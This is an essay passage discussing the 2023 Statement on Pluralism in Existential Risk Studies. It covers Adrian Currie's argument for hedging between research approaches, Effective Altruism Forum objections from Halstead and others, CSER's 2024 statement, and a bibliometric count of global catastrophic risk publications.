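In May 2023 CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop on pluralism. In August, eighteen of the participants published a signed declaration, *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023), which called for a wider range of methods, values and people in the field. Gideon Futerman of Oxford was the principal author. The signatories included Anders Sandberg, a long-standing colleague of Bostrom; David Thorstad, a critic of longtermism; and researchers from Stanford, Heidelberg and a Spanish-speaking organisation, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Only two gave CSER as their employer, and neither Cremer nor Kemp signed.

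The signatories did not agree on a definition of existential risk, and listed four. They gave four reasons for working together anyway:

1. The evidence is so sparse that nobody can make a decisive case for one approach, so researchers should hedge their bets by trying several.
2. People who disagree may reach ideas that none of them would have reached alone.
3. Reducing existential risk is largely a political task, and a varied field can build broader coalitions. Its members can support the same measure for different reasons.
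4. Nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right, and ethics affects both what counts as a catastrophe and how to respond to one.

They wanted more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology, archaeology and peace studies, and more participants from outside the United States and Northern Europe. They also wanted the community, instead of a few funders, to decide which approaches get support.

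They admitted that all this would take time and money, require influential people to give up some power, create more conflict in the field, and slow agreement on priorities. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years will see slower agreement as a serious drawback.

### Hot and cold searches

To support hedging, the signatories cite *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), which the philosopher of science Adrian Currie wrote while at CSER. Currie distinguishes "cold" searches, which examine answers close to those that already seem likely, from "hot" searches, which jump to distant ones. Most people asked to continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9. A hotter searcher might try 11, because 3, 5 and 7 are prime, or 2, because the decimal expansion of 359/2645 begins 0.13572.

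Currie thinks modern science rewards cold searches. Committees of established scientists award grants, and applicants usually have to state in advance what they expect to achieve. The head of a large laboratory who tries something unusual also puts junior colleagues' careers at risk. Those colleagues have reason to be careful, since only three or four percent of British doctoral students will get a permanent university post.

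This works for many subjects, but Currie thinks it works poorly for existential risk. The events are unprecedented, so researchers have no past cases to compare. The systems involved are hard to isolate and study piece by piece, and nobody has a complete list of the dangers.

This supports hedging more strongly when the evidence is more evenly balanced between approaches. Suppose ten teams are looking for a way to prevent some disaster, exactly one of five approaches can work, and a team using that approach has a 30% chance of success. If all five approaches are equally plausible and every team chooses the same one, the chance that anyone succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 19%. If two teams try each approach, the chance is 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

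If one approach instead has an 80% chance of being right and the others 5% each, putting two teams on each approach still gives a 51% chance of success, but putting all ten on the favourite gives about 78%. The best plan, with eight teams on the favourite and one on each of two others, adds less than one percentage point to that. The argument for hedging is therefore strong where the evidence is very weak, as it is for the chance of extinction from AI, and weak where scientists already have a well-tested method, as they do for tracking asteroids.

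Currie's work also shows a conflict between hedging and productive disagreement. A field can explore widely even if its members are cautious, as long as they work in separate groups with different starting assumptions. Currie cites the philosopher Kevin Zollman, who simulated scientists choosing between two methods without knowing which was better. When they could all see each other's results, an early run of bad luck could lead the whole group to abandon the better method. When they communicated less, some kept using it long enough to discover its merits. The signatories want "more active engagement" between approaches, which may help researchers improve their ideas but may also make them agree too soon.

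Currie calls his list of the causes of conservatism speculative, and warns that experimenting with scientists' incentives puts their livelihoods at risk. Some of the causes apply less to existential-risk research than to ordinary science, because much of the field grew up outside university departments and published online, though centralised funding clearly does apply.

### Objections to the statement

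Futerman posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers were mostly sceptical. A commenter called quinn complained of "applause-lighting", meaning words that win approval without committing anyone to anything. Quinn wanted a list of neglected ideas that deserve another look and a list of those that should stay neglected.

Futerman replied that the statement had to be vague for such a varied group to sign it. Futerman suggested that researchers could, for example, study vulnerability and exposure, diagram how one disaster leads to another, or look for ways to weaken the organisations that create the most risk, as Kemp proposes. Futerman also thought the field would have discussed a pause in AI development much earlier if people who worked on geoengineering and on AI had belonged to one community.

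This last example is the most useful because it identifies both a missing idea and the people who might have supplied it. But Cremer and Kemp had already raised the idea in 2021 and few of their colleagues took it up, so bringing in people with different ideas is not enough if their colleagues are not interested.

Larks, another commenter, observed that the field was overwhelmingly left-wing and asked how it could attract conservatives. Futerman suggested a philosophy of existential risk based on Edmund Burke, who in the eighteenth century described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, but he did not want to reduce politics to left and right. John Halstead, whose climate research Futerman had often debated, found it strange to praise broad coalitions without mentioning that almost all effective altruists apparently vote for left-wing parties. Halstead was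 right, because worry about the pace of AI crosses party lines in the United States and a coalition that excluded conservatives would lose many potential allies.

Halstead went further in comments that are now unnamed, though Futerman's replies show who wrote them. Halstead said that every appeal to diversity on the Forum had really been an attempt to turn effective altruism into another left-wing movement, and that the dissenters at CSER mainly wanted to merge it into the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. Halstead added that if differences were always a strength, the field should recruit homophobes and people who want China to invade Taiwan.

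Futerman denied the claim about Extinction Rebellion, on Kemp's behalf as well, and pointed out that CSER's best-known papers had nothing to do with the group. Futerman agreed that the field had to exclude some people, and wondered whether it should admit those who expect God to bring about the apocalypse. Futerman trusted a more pluralist community to decide its own limits, while Halstead wanted criteria before anyone called for more diversity.

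The signatories' four reasons suggest a rough rule that a newcomer is worth including if they bring a plausible method that nobody is using, a serious moral view or useful allies. As Futerman said, racists would drive out more people than they brought in. The rule doesn't settle every case, but it would have been a better answer to Halstead than a general appeal to difference.

After both had apologised for their tone, Halstead made a stronger argument. Halstead said that effective altruists are fewer than 1% of the people trying to do good, and that most of the rest work on causes such as climate change and homelessness, so making effective altruism more like them would reduce overall variety. Currie's analysis supports this, since separate groups with unusual assumptions help a population to explore. But the argument is a better defence of effective altruism than of existential-risk research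 as it now stands, where effective altruists are not a small minority and their donors provide much of the money.

The commenters also disagreed about hiring. Oscar Delaney wanted a world in which nationality did not predict who could take part in research, but mostly opposed favouring applicants from under-represented groups over those who did better in interviews and trial tasks. Delaney noted that the more qualities a funder selects for, the less it will get of each. Futerman preferred mentoring, wider advertising and fellowships in more countries, and gave the example of the DEGREES Initiative, which funds geoengineering research in developing countries. Futerman said it had built the world's largest geoengineering research team for less than the budget of one Cambridge fellowship programme. Such measures bring in more good applicants, so they largely avoid Delaney's trade-off.

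### Who speaks for the Cambridge centre?

Another commenter, who described CSER's internal discussions, thought Halstead was confusing the centre with its most visible members. The commenter said the founders had intended it to be pluralist, and the activist outlook Halstead disliked was more common there than at similar institutions. But when the whole centre discussed that outlook, members "regularly rejected" it as a majority position. Supporters of the outlook were keener to spread their views, which gave them "an outsized external footprint" and left less room for quieter dissenters.

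This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits the public objections that Belfield and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at CSER, made to Torres's attack on longtermism. The commenter expected a pluralist field to have the same problem, because the most assertive groups would dominate. Futerman accepted this, admitted to being "quite loud", and hoped that spreading control over funding would help. Anonymous discussion might help more. In the Delphi technique, a common forecasting method, experts answer separately, then revise their answers after reading a summary of everyone's, so a forceful speaker has less advantage.

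CSER (2024) published another statement that March, with 27 supporters including Kemp, Ord, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Beard, Rees and Tallinn. They said that scientific methods and peer review are essential for identifying and measuring new threats, but that everyone must have a say in how society responds. This partly answers another of Halstead's objections, that Futerman could not consistently defer both to experts and to the majority. The supporters also recalled experts who had wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions would die in famines, or warned that humanity would "degenerate", and whose campaigns harmed people they judged unfit to make their own decisions about having children. The 2023 statement had not mentioned eugenics, and Futerman said that some readers had criticised the omission.

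Kemp and Ord could both sign partly because "a say" might mean anything from a public consultation to a binding vote. But members of the opposing camps have also done research together. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) has twelve authors, including Kemp, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg.

The supporters of the 2024 statement argued for fighting injustice now because it makes people more resilient and because it "is what makes humanity worth defending". The second reason does not depend on whether justice reduces risk. Beard developed a similar idea in *Existential Hope* (2025), which presents shared hopes and collective wisdom as the alternative to individual powerlessness. In a 2025 book review for the *Church Times*, Stephen Cherry, Dean of Chapel at King's College, Cambridge, wrote that Beard sees the forces threatening humanity as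 already at work "diminishing, oppressing, and dehumanising the most vulnerable". Cherry therefore sees the big question as the end of humanity in the moral sense, not the end of the species.

On this view, including everyone is part of the goal as well as a means to it. But the view also makes the meaning of "humanity" contested, much as Bostrom and Ord did with "potential". Someone who studies asteroids only to prevent deaths can accept Wells-Jensen and Beard's practical argument without accepting this moral one.

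### What would count as evidence?

Better data could settle some of the practical questions. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, made the first systematic count of the field's publications. In OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, they found 3,437 documents that mention "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They grouped these by shared references and kept 1,105 for their review. Annual output grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

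About 75% of the authors were men, judging by their first names, and so were all ten of the most prolific. Men made up about 85% of authors in research on food security and resilience, but much closer to half in research on pandemics and biotechnology. Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the publications. The topics were more varied than the authors. AI was the largest, followed closely by climate change, and the field had spread from philosophy and governance to subjects such as food supply well before the 2023 statement.

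The method probably exaggerates how narrow the field is, because it finds only people who use two English phrases. Scholars have studied nuclear war for decades, but it did not appear as a separate topic, perhaps because many of them use other terms. Jehn signed the 2023 statement and Kemp co-wrote the review, but they published their data and code, so sceptics can check the results.

The data end in July 2024, less than a year after the statement, so they provide a baseline but cannot show whether the statement changed anything. The 2018 survey by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh provides an older baseline for institutions and teaching.

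| What to compare | Baseline | Known change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | About 75% men, and about 60% of publications from the US and Britain | None measured |
| Topics | AI first, climate change second, no separate group on nuclear war | None measured |
| Research centres | Six of the seven named in 2018 were in Europe or the US | Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 |
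| Teaching | Courses or workshops at four universities in Europe and the US in 2018 | Cambridge announced a full-time master's course |

Anyone could now repeat the count for later years. If a year's publications had 300 authors, a fall in the share of men from 75% to 73% could easily be chance, but a fall to 60% could not. Even a large fall would not prove the statement caused it, since universities everywhere have been trying to recruit more women.

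It also would not show the improvement in research that the signatories' argument for hedging predicts. Grant lotteries might provide better evidence. Futerman suggested that funders could enter every proposal above a minimum standard into a draw, and Currie noted that some funders were already trying new ways of allocating money. If a funder chose half of its projects by lottery and half by the usual committee, it could compare after five years how many methods or findings from each half other researchers had used. The assessors should not know how each project was chosen, and should include people from outside the field, because judges who shared the field's assumptions might undervalue unusual work.
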